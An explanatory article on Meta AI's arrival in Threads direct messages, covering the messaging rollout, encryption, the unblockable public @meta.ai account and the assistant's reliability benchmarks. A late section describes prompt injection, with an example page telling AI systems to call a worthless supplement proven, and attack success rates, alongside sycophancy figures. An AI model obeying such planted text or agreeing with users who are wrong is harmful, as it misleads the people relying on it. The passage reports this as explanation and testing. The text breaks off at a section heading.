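# Meta AI in Threads Direct Messages

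## Threads, its private messages and the Meta AI assistant

Threads is a social network for short public posts. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched it in July 2023 as a rival to X, formerly Twitter. A standard post holds up to 500 characters, and anyone can read it and its replies unless the author's account is private. Threads had no inbox of its own for private messages until July 2025. On 27 July 2026, Meta began adding its AI assistant, Meta AI, to that inbox worldwide, as Engadget reported in *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*.

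The plan for Threads took shape after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Word leaked that December that Meta was looking for ways to challenge Twitter, according to Platformer's *Meta unspools Threads*, which drew on an interview with Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Mosseri's group built the app on top of Instagram. People logged in with an Instagram account, kept the same username and could follow the same accounts. Anyone they had blocked on Instagram stayed blocked on Threads, according to the app's Microsoft store listing.

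Threads launched in more than 100 countries at once. Meta delayed its release in the European Union until December 2023 while it discussed with regulators whether the service complied with local law (The Irish Times, *Threads messaging to be rolled out in Ireland over ‘next few days’*, 2025). Threads had 500 million users by June 2026 (Hutchinson, *Threads reaches 500 million user milestone*, 2026).

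### An inbox separate from Instagram's

A direct message, or DM, is a message in an app's private inbox that users outside the conversation cannot see. Threads used Instagram's inbox for its first two years. In April 2024 Meta tested a "Message" button on Threads profiles, but it sent messages to the recipient's Instagram inbox, and Social Media Today expected many users to be disappointed. The arrangement suited people who knew each other from Instagram, but it was awkward for people who had met in a Threads discussion, because they had to switch to another app, and often to a different circle of contacts, to keep talking.

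Meta changed course in June 2025 by testing a separate inbox in Hong Kong, Thailand and Argentina, as described in 9to5Mac's *Threads is getting native DMs as Meta reverses course*. The general launch followed on 1 July. In its announcement, *Introducing Messaging and Highlighted Perspectives on Threads* (2025), Meta called messaging one of the features users had requested most. It also reported that more than a third of daily Threads users with connections followed mostly different accounts on Threads than on Instagram. This helps explain the decision, since Instagram's inbox was a poor fit for messaging the people those users followed on Threads.

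The first version supported only one-to-one conversations, and both people had to be at least 18. Meta allowed messages only "between your Threads followers or mutual followers from Instagram", which leaves some doubt about whether both people had to follow each other on Threads. 9to5Mac took it to mean that users could message people who followed them back on Threads, or people with whom they shared a mutual follow on Instagram.

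That age limit is higher than the minimum age for a Threads account, which is 13 according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education website. Hwb adds that the app has no rigorous way of checking ages. A 15-year-old could therefore post and reply in public but could not use direct messages.

ITP Live's *Threads Introduces Direct Messaging, Underscoring Its Evolution Beyond Instagram* listed the large markets of Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union as excluded from the first phase. Meta's launch text named no excluded countries and gave no reason for any exclusions.

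### What changed between July 2025 and July 2026

Within three months, on 12 September 2025, Meta announced that people would soon be able to message accounts they did not follow. It presented the change mainly as a way to help creators find collaborators and paid work, and acknowledged that "not everyone wants an open inbox".

Meta introduced three controls with the change. Messages from people the recipient did not follow went to a separate requests folder, where Meta disabled links and media, and Meta capped the number of requests a person could send. A setting called "Only People You Follow" turned these requests off entirely. Meta also promised to detect spam and harmful messages and move them to a hidden folder.

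Threads added group chats on 15 October 2025. Users could add up to 50 of their followers to a group and name it. By then, direct messages also supported photos, videos, GIFs and stickers.

The same day, Meta said that messaging would reach the European Union "over the next few days", about three months after the American launch. European users got all the features at once, including group chats and the message controls. The October update does not mention Japan, Australia or the United Kingdom, and Meta's announcement gives no date for any of the three. Since December 2025, Australia has barred people under 16 from holding a Threads account, under restrictions overseen by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator.

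Early reports, including one in The Verge, said that Threads messages worked in a web browser from the day they launched. The technology writer John Gruber could not find them on a computer in August 2025. He concluded that the reports were wrong for most people, but allowed that Meta might have been running a limited test (Gruber, 2025).

Meta announced the web version of Threads messaging on 5 May 2026, ten months after the launch on phones. Connor Hayes, who runs Threads, said it had been users' most frequent request since messaging began, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is patching a major Threads oversight, and it's about time*. For the first group of users, a paper-plane icon in the left-hand menu opened the inbox. They could hold one-to-one conversations and send posts to each other. Meta said group chats would follow but gave no date. The privacy settings carried over from the phone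 app, as Mendes noted in *Threads starts rolling out DMs on the web*.

Meta said the web inbox would "soon" reach most countries for users aged 18 and older, so the July 2025 age limit still applied less than three months before the assistant arrived.

### Messages that Meta is able to read

Threads messaging launched without end-to-end encryption and still does not have it. Most apps scramble a message on its way across the internet, but the company's servers can unscramble it when it arrives. With end-to-end encryption, the keys that unscramble a message exist only on the participants' devices, so the company carrying the message cannot read it.

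If a woman sends her brother her bank account number on WhatsApp, Meta's servers relay an encrypted message that only his phone can decrypt. Meta would have the technical means to read the number if she sent it on Threads.

Meta itself has argued for this kind of protection. In *Our Approach to Safer Private Messaging* (2021), it gave much the same example, of photos or banking details sent to family and friends, to explain why it planned to make end-to-end encryption the default in both Instagram and Messenger, Facebook's inbox. In *Building end to end security for Messenger* (2023), Meta said the contents of messages should stay confidential "even if the provider wants to access" them. It also wanted outsiders to be able to check this, so it published two white papers on how the system worked and supported a browser extension that let security researchers be more confident that the code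 they were examining was the code in use everywhere.

At the launch, a spokesperson, Alec Booker, told The Verge that "Threads will not support end-to-end encryption for messaging". Gruber, who quoted the statement, called the omission "unconscionable" for a new service in 2025. Gruber argued that Meta should have offered encrypted messages or none, for its own good as much as its users', because a company should not want to be able to look at private messages. After running into an old friend on Threads, Gruber used the chat for little more than swapping phone numbers, and the two moved to Apple's iMessage.

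One argument for the decision is that Meta can more easily keep its promise to catch spam and harmful messages when its systems can examine what people write, and an inbox open to strangers needs such filtering more than one limited to friends. This is an inference, since Booker gave no reason for the decision in the remarks Gruber quotes.

By the summer of 2026 Threads was also less of an exception among Meta's apps. Instagram had never encrypted messages by default, but users in some regions could switch encryption on. Meta withdrew that option on 8 May 2026, three days after it announced Threads messages on the web, and said very few people had used it. Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, rejected that explanation because few people will ever find and switch on a setting that is off by default and missing in many places. The objection is fair, since low use of a half-hidden option is weak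 evidence of how many people want encryption. WhatsApp has encrypted messages by default since 2016, which shows that encryption can work at very large scale without users having to do anything, though not how many of them would choose it.

End-to-end encryption prevents the company that carries a message from reading it. In a conversation with Meta AI, however, Meta also runs the system that has to process the message.

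### What Meta AI is, and where it was before Threads

Meta AI is Meta's general-purpose AI assistant, available inside Meta's other apps and as a separate app. A person types a question or request in ordinary language and gets a written answer. On Messenger's website, Meta suggests using it for quick answers, how-to advice and homework help, and notes that it works only in some languages and countries.

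The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to an input. During training, the program predicts the next piece of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to improve later predictions. After a vast number of these adjustments, it can plausibly continue almost any text, including a conversation. If a user asks what to cook with eggs and spinach, the model can write a recipe piece by piece from patterns it learned in training, without looking one up. Meta AI has used models from a family called Muse since April 2026, when Meta released the first of them, Muse Spark.

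They are also multimodal, which means they can take in images or video as well as text. Someone can photograph a confusing parking sign and ask whether parking is free on Sundays, instead of typing out the sign's text.

Meta introduced a test version of the assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram on 27 September 2023 for users in the United States. To use it, a person had to start a new message and choose the option to create an AI chat, or type "@MetaAI" and a question in a group conversation, where everyone in the group could see the reply.

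In April 2024 Meta added Meta AI to the search bars of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and began offering it in English in more than a dozen countries outside the United States. People could now use the search bar at the top of their Instagram or Messenger inbox to ask the assistant questions as well as to find contacts. WhatsApp had the same kind of search bar, along with a round icon on the chat list that opened a conversation with Meta AI.

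Meta AI again arrived late in the European Union. In March 2025, Meta began rolling out a text-only version across 41 European countries. It released a separate Meta AI app in April 2025.

Threads had no inbox until July 2025, and the inbox launched without Meta AI. The assistant first appeared on Threads in May 2026, when Meta began testing in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore an account, @meta.ai, that posts and replies publicly. The assistant came to the inbox later, and Meta told Engadget that it was responding to people who wanted the assistant's help without having to ask for it publicly.

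## The private chat and the public account

On 27 July 2026, Meta gave Threads users a private chat, a one-to-one conversation with Meta AI in the Threads inbox. Meta offered the chat worldwide and kept the public account, @meta.ai, as a test in five countries. Most of the anger at Meta AI on Threads has been about the public account, because users cannot block it.

### Asking about a post in private

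In the private chat, people can send the assistant Threads posts, images, links and videos and ask follow-up questions, according to the statement Meta gave Engadget. Meta said users had asked for more "context", meaning the background needed to understand a post.

Suppose a user sees a post that says only "Row 14. Never again", above a photograph of an empty stadium. The replies are jokes that make sense only to people who know the story. She sends the post to her chat with Meta AI and asks, "What happened here?" The assistant might reply that the organisers called off a concert after the audience had sat down. She then asks, "Will people get their money back?" She doesn't need to name the concert, because the post and the first answer are part of the conversation. Neither her followers nor the person who wrote the post see her questions.

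With the public account, she would have had to post her first question as a reply, under her own name, where everyone making the jokes could see it.

Meta's claim that people wanted to ask in private is believable. Whatschat's *Meta AI Integration on Threads Sparks Debate*, a repost of a Fast Company article, quotes Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, as saying when the test began that conversations on the app move fast and that many people want to look things up before jumping in. The public account served that purpose badly because people had to post publicly before they could look anything up with it.

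Still, Meta has published no figures on the feedback. It already offered private conversations with the assistant in its other apps, so it might well have brought them to Threads without any requests. It was also working on private answers when the public test began. The 12 May update to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced both that test and a test of "side chats", in which a person taps the Meta AI icon in a group chat and gets an answer, based on the group's discussion, that the rest of the group cannot see. Meta's July statement covers only one-to-one conversations, so it is unclear whether people can use the assistant in a group chat on Threads.

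### Who "all users" covers

Meta said the global rollout would start that Monday, according to *Threads users can now chat with Meta AI in their DMs* (2026), a TechCrunch report reposted by Ammon News. The Hungarian site PCWPlus, in *Mindenhova beköltözik a Meta AI, amihez Mark Zuckerbergnek köze van*, described the rollout as gradual, with every user eventually getting access. Engadget's headline, which said "all Threads users" could now message Meta AI, and The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026) both overstated the feature's availability that day.

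The release probably included the European Union, since it already had both Meta AI and Threads messaging. *El asistente Meta AI se incorpora a los mensajes directos de Threads* (2026), from the Madrid news agency Europa Press, mentioned no exception for Spain or the rest of the EU, and PCWPlus mentioned none for Hungary. But both outlets were relaying Meta's worldwide announcement, and neither described anyone using the chat in the EU. Meta's earlier launches reached the EU late, so some caution is reasonable. Meta has also not said whether European users can send the Threads chat pictures and videos, which the first European version of Meta AI could not handle.

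The evidence is thinner for the United Kingdom. Engadget's *Meta AI will launch in six more countries today, including the UK* reported the earlier expansion that made the assistant available there, but Meta's announcements gave no date for the inbox's arrival. British users who have the inbox should also have the assistant, since Meta called the rollout global.

People under 18 most likely could not chat privately with Meta AI on Threads, although Meta did not say so. The private chat takes place in the Threads inbox, which was still limited to people 18 and over in May 2026. Meta does let teenagers talk to the assistant elsewhere, so the obstacle is the inbox. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* describes a tool that shows parents the topics their children have raised with Meta AI on Instagram and Messenger. The tool does not cover Threads, which is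 consistent with teenagers having no private chat there but does not prove it. Teenagers do use Threads, since Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Threads allows parents to see who their teens have blocked* that the app began letting parents see which accounts their teenagers had blocked in October 2026.

"All users" therefore seems to mean all adults who have the Threads inbox, in countries and languages that Meta AI supports.

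The assistant may appear in the inbox unasked, though this is less certain. Mitchell (2026), in *Threads Adds Private Meta AI Chats in Your DMs*, wrote that users would find it listed as a contact, as on Instagram and WhatsApp. Engadget and The Next Web did not describe the inbox, so the point rests on one fairly weak source. The Next Web called the private chat "opt-in by definition" because nobody has to message the assistant. That is true of the conversation, but perhaps not of the contact entry. Meta has not said whether users can remove the entry.

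### Tagging the assistant in public

The public test began on 12 May 2026. To use it, a person had to be in one of the five test countries and have a public Threads account. They could then write @meta.ai and a question in their own post or in a reply to someone else's. The reply came from the @meta.ai account and, according to Social Media Today, contained only text. WERSM's *Threads Is Testing Its Own Version Of The Grok Moment* noted that the reply was in the language of the original post.

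If a user in Mexico City sees a stranger's post in Spanish praising a film, she can tag Meta AI in a reply and ask where to stream it. Meta AI then answers below her question in a few lines of Spanish. The stranger and anyone else who opens the conversation can read the answer, though nobody asked the stranger whether an AI could join the discussion under the post.

Meta's published conditions did not include a minimum age, so a 16-year-old in Mexico with a public account may have been able to question the assistant publicly but not in private. That would be odd, and Meta may have applied an age limit without announcing it.

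The idea closely resembles a feature of X, where users tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies in public. Almost every viral post on X has at least one prominent reply asking Grok whether the post is true, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*. Meta suggested milder questions. Peters (2026), in *Meta won’t let you block its AI account on Threads*, reported that a video at the top of the account's profile suggested asking why everyone is obsessed with matcha or how to pronounce "Cannes". Meta also suggested asking for recipes for dishes that people come across on Threads, and EMARKETER's *Threads adds Meta AI replies* gave the example of asking for links to brands. But the tag works the same way for any question, so people can also use it to ask whether somebody's claim is true, as they do with Grok.

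A bad answer in public also reaches more people than one in a private chat, which misleads one person, at least at first. MediaPost's *Threads Tests AI Integration, Angers Users* noted that Grok had given antisemitic answers on X and called itself "MechaHitler", though MediaPost thought Meta's assistant had more safeguards.

Reports differ on whether people outside the five countries can see the account. In July, Engadget wrote that users "in those regions" could read Meta AI's posts and tag it, which implies that users elsewhere could do neither. But its launch-day report, *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot*, said that everyone on the platform could view the account, though most could not interact with it. MediaPost also found that all users could see it. According to Social Media Today, Meta said that anyone in the app could read the assistant's replies through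 the @meta.ai profile.

The May reports are more convincing because they are based on Meta's own description and on reporters looking at the account. Anyone on Threads can read what @meta.ai writes, but only people in the test countries can get it to reply to them. If a user in Singapore tags the assistant in a conversation, a user in Canada who opens that conversation should see the reply like any other.

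It is not known how often the account's posts appear in the feeds of people outside the test. Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* explains that the feed mixes posts from accounts a person follows with recommendations drawn from public content across the app. Posts by @meta.ai are public, so the system could recommend them anywhere unless Meta has blocked it from doing so. Meta has not disclosed whether it has.

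### The missing block button

On the day the test began, users discovered that they could not block @meta.ai. The three-dot menu on a Threads profile normally contains a block option, but Peters found none on this one. Some users reported the account as spam, because a report usually ends with an offer to block the account, but the block did not take effect. Karissa Bell of Engadget also reported it as spam and never got the offer. According to Peters, other users saw a block option but got an error when they tapped it.

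These different outcomes could be due to a fault or a deliberate exemption that Meta had not applied evenly across the app. The exemption seems more likely, because Meta did not call the missing option a mistake when reporters asked about it, and users still could not block the account when the private chat arrived in July.

Angry replies piled up under the account's announcement. MediaPost quoted one user who wrote, "Either I get to block you or I uninstall this godforsaken app". "Users cannot block Meta AI" became the top trend on Threads, with more than a million posts by the app's own count. The subject spread very widely, but the figure counts posts rather than people and probably includes jokes and repeated complaints by the same users. The trend later disappeared from the lists that Bell and Peters saw. Neither established why, and trends can also disappear without anyone intervening.

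In response, Meta spokesperson Christine Pai told Peters that "users can manage their Meta AI experience during the test". Pai said anyone who wanted to see fewer replies from the assistant could mute or hide them, or choose "Not interested" on any Meta AI post. Pai did not explain why users could not block the account.

The three controls do different things. Suppose Ana, a baker, posts a photo of a loaf, and a stranger replies, tagging @meta.ai to ask whether the bread is safe for diabetics.

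If Ana mutes @meta.ai, its posts and replies disappear from her feed. Instagram's help centre, which also covers Threads, describes muting this way for accounts that a person follows, and Pai's advice implies that muting @meta.ai works even for people who don't follow it. Muting changes only what Ana sees, so the answer about diabetics stays under her photograph, where her customers can read it. The help page mentions only the feed, so she may still see the assistant's replies when she opens a conversation. The Next Web contradicts Instagram's description, reporting that the assistant's posts still appear in the feed after a user mutes its replies. Without a test of the app, Instagram's description is the better guide to what muting should do.

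"Not interested" is weaker. Ana can use it to indicate that she did not care for a particular post, and the recommendation system considers this when selecting others, according to Meta's *User Control*. She may still see the account again, and the option does not affect the reply under her photograph.

Hiding is the only one of the three that affects other readers. Ana taps the menu next to the reply and chooses "Hide for everyone", and the reply moves to a covered section at the bottom of the conversation. According to Instagram, only Ana and the account that wrote the reply can then see it there, so the stranger who asked the question would apparently no longer see the answer. Ana can hide a reply only after it has appeared, and only under her own posts. She has to do this again each time someone tags the assistant.

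Threads also has general settings that help, although Meta did not mention them in its answer. The "Following" feed shows only posts from accounts a person follows, newest first, so Ana could use it to avoid recommended posts from @meta.ai. She could also add "@meta.ai" to her list of hidden words, which filters posts containing those words out of her feed and covers replies to her posts that contain them. That might catch the stranger's question, because it contains the tag, but not the assistant's answer if the answer leaves out the account's name. Meta has not said whether the filter works on account names.

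Blocking goes further than these other controls, which limit only what Ana or her readers see of the assistant. Meta says a blocked account can no longer find the blocker's profile, view their content or send them messages, so a block would also limit what the assistant's account could see of Ana.

### Whether people should be able to block it

Meta has not defended the exemption, but it could make a reasonable case. If a blocked account cannot view the blocker's posts, Ana's block would presumably stop the assistant from answering anyone's questions about her photograph. The problem is more serious when a post contains a false claim, since its author could block @meta.ai to stop readers from publicly checking the claim with it. A person who dislikes the assistant can mute it without affecting anyone else.

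The private chat has weakened this argument. Since July, readers who doubt a claim have been able to send the post to Meta AI in their inbox and ask about it, so they would lose much less if the post's author kept the assistant out of the replies. Meta could also build a one-way block that hides @meta.ai from the blocker, including inside conversations, but leaves it available to others. That would satisfy many of the people who complained in May, though not someone like Ana, who objects to an AI answering under her posts.

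One argument against the exemption is that it is inconsistent, since users can block every other account on Threads, including those of companies and politicians. The Next Web contrasted the public account with the private chat, which affects only people who choose to use it. The public account puts AI-generated text next to other people's posts whether or not they want it there, and most of the controls only make it less visible. Another argument is that hiding replies takes more effort than blocking. A block stops unwanted contact before it happens, while replies have to be hidden one by one afterwards, which is a small nuisance for most people but tedious for someone with half a million followers.

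Blocking the account would protect privacy less than some users may expect. It would cut off that one account, but Meta would still run the service that stores and displays every post.

Bluesky, a smaller rival to X and Threads, shows what can happen when people can block an AI assistant's account. Its former chief executive, Jay Graber, announced an AI assistant for building custom feeds. Before the product had launched, and when its account had posted only an introduction, it became the second most blocked account on the network, after US Vice President JD Vance's, according to Engadget. The people who blocked it were reacting to the idea, since they could not yet try the assistant. Meta could expect a similar reaction if it let people block Meta AI. That may be why it doesn't, but Meta has not said so.

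Meta had faced a similar dispute on Instagram, where users found AI-generated profiles with invented personalities and discovered that they could not block them. Meta called that a bug and quickly shut the project down. It lost little by doing so, because the profiles were already old and many were inactive, according to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*. The profiles had drawn attention after an interview in which Hayes, now the head of Threads, said that Meta's future AI characters would exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do". Users cannot block @meta.ai either, although they can block ordinary accounts. A quick shutdown is much less likely this time because the account belongs to Meta's main assistant.

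### The two routes side by side

| | Private chat | Public account |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the answer | No other users | Anyone on Threads |
| Where people can use it | Worldwide, apparently for adults with the Threads inbox | Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore |
| How to ask | Send a message or share a post in the inbox | Tag @meta.ai from a public account |
| How to avoid it | Do not message it | Mute it, choose "Not interested", or hide its replies under one's own posts; no block |

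Little of this appears to have changed by early December 2026, nearly seven months after the test began. Meta does not appear to have announced a sixth country or a way to block the account. In May, Hayes had said that the public test would start in a handful of countries and "expand over time". In July, Meta was still considering feedback before making the account more widely available, according to Ammon News.

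## How the assistant answers, and how reliable its answers are

When someone sends a Threads post to Meta AI and asks about it, software has to turn the post into a form the language model can process, find any other information needed to answer, and generate a reply. Meta has described parts of this process for Meta AI in general but has published almost nothing about how it works in Threads, so some of the steps can only be inferred from how similar assistants usually work.

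### From a shared post to a reply

Suppose a user sees a photo of a metro station under a metre of water, captioned "Line 4 this morning". He sends the post to his chat with Meta AI and asks, "Is this real?"

The model receives the caption and the question as tokens, short pieces of text that are each assigned a number. In most such systems, the software also divides the photograph into small squares and converts each one into numbers, so the model can process the words and picture together. Meta says it built Muse Spark "from the ground up to integrate visual information", but has not published the details.

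Meta has not said what Threads sends to the model along with a shared post. The post's date, its author's name and the replies would help here, especially if someone had already replied that the picture was several years old.

The model can't answer the question from the photograph alone, and its training ended before this morning. Assistants usually solve this with retrieval, in which the model generates a search query, and separate software runs the search and adds the text of the results to the model's input before it writes an answer. Muse Spark can use outside tools in this way. Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, listed "built-in search with citations" among the features of a later version in a testimonial for Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), but he was describing the version Meta sells to developers.

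Meta AI can also draw on public posts from Meta's own apps. In April, Meta said that people looking up a place could see public posts by locals, and that people asking about a trending topic would get an answer drawn partly from posts. It planned to add photos, posts and Reels, its short videos, to the answers and credit their creators. The new features started in the United States, in the Meta AI app and on its website. Meta expected Muse Spark to make it possible "over time" to cite what people share on Threads. Meta has not said whether the private chat in Threads searches public posts, the web or both.

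Public posts suit some questions better than others. If a user asks why everyone is joking about a politician's hat, the jokes themselves are the best evidence. Posts are poor evidence of whether Line 4 flooded, because hundreds of posts that agree may all have copied their caption from one unknown photographer.

The model generates the reply piece by piece from the post, the question and any search results. It might write that the picture shows an earlier flood and link to a newspaper article about that flood. Assistants don't usually check the finished sentence separately against the article, so they can link to a real source and still misstate its contents.

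The user then asks, "Is the line running now?" Chat software usually sends the model the whole conversation again, with the new question at the end. All of it has to fit in the model's context window, the amount of material it can process at once. *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists a window of 262,000 tokens for the first Muse Spark and 1 million for version 1.1. Either is far more than a normal chat needs. But if the first reply put the station in the wrong city, that mistake is now in the input, and the answer about the trains will probably be about the wrong city too.

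### Muse Spark and the version used in Threads

Meta released the Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026 and called it "small and fast by design". A smaller model needs less computing power for each word it generates, which suits a free assistant with a very large number of users. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta did not disclose the model's size, internal design or training data, so outsiders cannot check how small it is.

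In the Meta AI app, people can choose between Instant mode, which is for quick answers, and Thinking mode. In Thinking mode, the model first generates intermediate working, which takes a few extra moments, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026). For the metro photograph, the working might include comparing the platform signs with the real station names on Line 4.

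Meta also trained the model to keep this working short by rewarding correct answers and penalizing thinking time. On some tests, the results first improved as the working got longer. The penalty then led the model to solve problems with far fewer tokens, after which the working grew again and the results improved further.

For bigger requests, Meta AI can run several subagents, which are instances of the model that work on different parts of a task at the same time. In Meta's example of planning a family trip to Florida, one subagent drafts an itinerary, another compares Orlando with the Keys, and another looks for children's activities. A more powerful mode called Contemplating, which also runs several agents in parallel, scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Meta has not said whether people in Threads can choose a mode or whether the chat there ever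 uses subagents, though most questions about a single post would not need them.

Meta released version 1.1 on 9 July, less than three weeks before the private chat arrived in Threads, and has released stronger models since.

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Where Meta said people could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Meta AI app and website; from 12 May, gradually in Meta's other apps, including Threads |
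| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Thinking mode in the Meta AI app and website; developers |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Developers, and Meta's coding tool, Muse Code |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Developers and Muse Code; the Muse agent to follow |

Meta has not said which version of its model answers in Threads. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes 1.1 as "the updated model powering Meta AI", which would include Threads if Meta meant it literally. But Meta's announcement of the model mentioned only Thinking mode in the Meta AI app and website.

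People can send videos to the private chat in Threads, which is indirect evidence that the chat runs on Muse Spark 1.1. The first Muse Spark could take in text, images and speech, according to *Life After Llama*, while version 1.1 also takes in video, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. But an older model could also handle a video as a series of still pictures, so 1.1 is only the best guess.

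The later models have probably not reached Threads. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that version 1.3 went to developers and Muse Code. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) said that the model would soon run in Muse, the company's separate personal agent, starting with subscribers. It did not list Meta AI among the products that would get the model.

### What the tests of version 1.1 measured

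Artificial Analysis, which helped Meta evaluate the model before its release, scored version 1.1 at 51 on an index that combines many tests. The first Muse Spark had scored 43, and the leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Much of the index covers coding and professional work, so it is a weak measure of how well the assistant explains a post.

A more useful part of it is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The first Muse Spark answered 45% of the questions correctly and version 1.1 only 41%. But the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, fell from 73% to 38%. Out of every 100 questions, then, the first version gave about 40 wrong answers and version 1.1 about 22. Artificial Analysis attributed the gain to abstention, meaning that the newer model more often declined to answer when it would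 have been wrong.

That improvement helps someone asking about a post, since "I don't know" does less damage than a confident mistake. It may not carry over fully to Threads, though. Artificial Analysis ran the model at its highest reasoning setting, where it took about 21 seconds to begin an answer. Few people would wait that long in a chat, and Meta may well use a faster setting there.

Most of Meta's safety report is about catastrophic risks. Meta tested whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it might escape human control. Meta could not rule out a high risk in the weapons and cyberattack areas if the model had no safeguards. It rated the risk remaining with safeguards as "moderate or lower" in all three areas.

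The report also covers calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 90 should be right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 50 percentage points in the first version to 23 in version 1.1. Meta got these figures by prompting the model for a confidence score with every answer. Threads users normally get no score and have to judge from the wording how sure to be.

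Meta also tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Version 1.1 agreed with the user in 49% of the test cases where it should have disagreed, down from 58% for the first version. The rate was 46% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meta chose difficult cases, so the 49% rate does not apply to mistaken users in general. Still, the result is a reason to ask a neutral question such as "Is this real?" instead of a leading one such as "This is fake, isn't it?"

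The most relevant weakness is input hallucination, where a model describes something that is not in the material it received. In an automated audit of 173 scenarios, version 1.1 averaged 1.67 on a scale from 1, the best score, to 10. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.22 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.34. All three scores are low, and the scenarios were deliberately hard, but Meta named input hallucination as the main area for improvement. In Threads, the input is often the post that the user wants explained, and a user who shares a long thread to avoid reading it will not notice an invented detail.

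It is unclear how far Meta's figures can be trusted. In April 2025 the company faced accusations that it had manipulated an earlier model's test results, which a former Meta executive denied, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also noted that Meta had not compared version 1.1 with its rivals' newest models. However, the safety report includes results that make Meta look worse than its competitors, which a company that wanted only to flatter its model would have left out.

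None of the published tests had the model judge whether social media posts were true, though many people are likely to use it for that.

### Evidence from other chatbots

The closest evidence comes from X, where people publicly ask chatbots to check facts. *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), by Thomas Renault and colleagues, including Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, analyses about 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests that users sent to Grok and to the account of Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025.

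Researchers compared Grok's and Perplexity's verdicts on a sample of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans about 55% of the time and Perplexity about 58%, while the human fact-checkers agreed with each other about 64% of the time. Many posts mix truth with exaggeration, so careful people can reasonably rate them differently. The chatbots did modestly worse than the professionals, though the sample was small.

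In an experiment with about 1,600 Americans, the researchers also found that reading a chatbot's verdict changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. So these answers influence people whether they are right or wrong.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested how well assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common. In 31% of answers they were serious, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of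 its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

Neither study included Meta AI, and both tested systems from 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the percentages are a poor forecast of how Meta AI performs in Threads today. The types of error are a better guide. For example, an assistant that attributes a claim to the wrong newspaper has misused its search results, which a model with more knowledge can still do.

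### When the story has only just broken

Meta promoted the public account as a help in fast-moving conversations, which are also where the assistant has the least to work with.

Twenty minutes after the metro photograph appears, the transport operator may not have published anything, and reporters may not have reached the station. A search will return the post, copies of it, and perhaps a website that has written up the copies. The model can produce a fluent paragraph from this material as easily as from a dozen careful reports, and the two paragraphs may look equally reliable. At that point, the assistant should say that nobody has confirmed the flood. The increase in abstention that Artificial Analysis measured is encouraging, but its test used questions with settled answers, so it didn't measure whether the model can recognise that a question has no settled answer yet.

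Old information can also make an assistant's answers wrong. In the broadcasters' test, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope weeks after he had died. News outlets had widely reported the correct answer by then, so an assistant can avoid this kind of error if it runs a search. Searching doesn't help with events that no one has reported yet.

A user can partly compensate by asking which sources the answer came from and when they were published. If every source is another post from the same morning, the user knows that many people are repeating the claim but still has very little evidence about whether it is true.

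### Posts that contain instructions

Someone can also design a shared post or link to mislead the assistant. Prompt injection means placing text in a post or page so that an AI treats it as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives the user's question and the shared material as one stream of tokens. The model is trained to follow the user and treat the rest as information, but there is no firm barrier between the two.

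For example, a page selling a worthless supplement might include an instruction for AI systems to describe the product as proven. If a reader who doubted the page sent the link to Meta AI and got a reassuring answer, she would be worse off than if she had not asked, because the seller's claim would now seem to come from a neutral assistant.

Meta found that version 1.1 resists such attacks much better than the first Muse Spark. In AgentDojo, a test in which attackers try to make an AI agent misuse its tools (for instance, to transfer money), they succeeded on the first attempt in 0.7% of cases, down from 11.9%, and within five attempts in 2.5%, down from 33.8%.

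Attackers who keep trying can still succeed, however. The security company Gray Swan also attacked version 1.1 for Meta, and a single attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time. When Gray Swan tried 100 different attacks on each target, at least one worked for 24% of the targets. Someone who posts publicly can also try many wordings with little effort, and could test them in their own chat with Meta AI before publishing the one that works.

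These tests involved agents that could take actions, so a successful attack would be more dangerous than in a chat that only answers questions. As far as Meta has disclosed, the assistant in Threads only answers questions, so the main danger is a misleading answer. Meta also adds protections outside the model, such as a detector for injected instructions, and says it applies system-level safeguards in Meta AI. It has not published any tests of posts and links shared in Threads.

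### Whether a private mistake is worse than a public one

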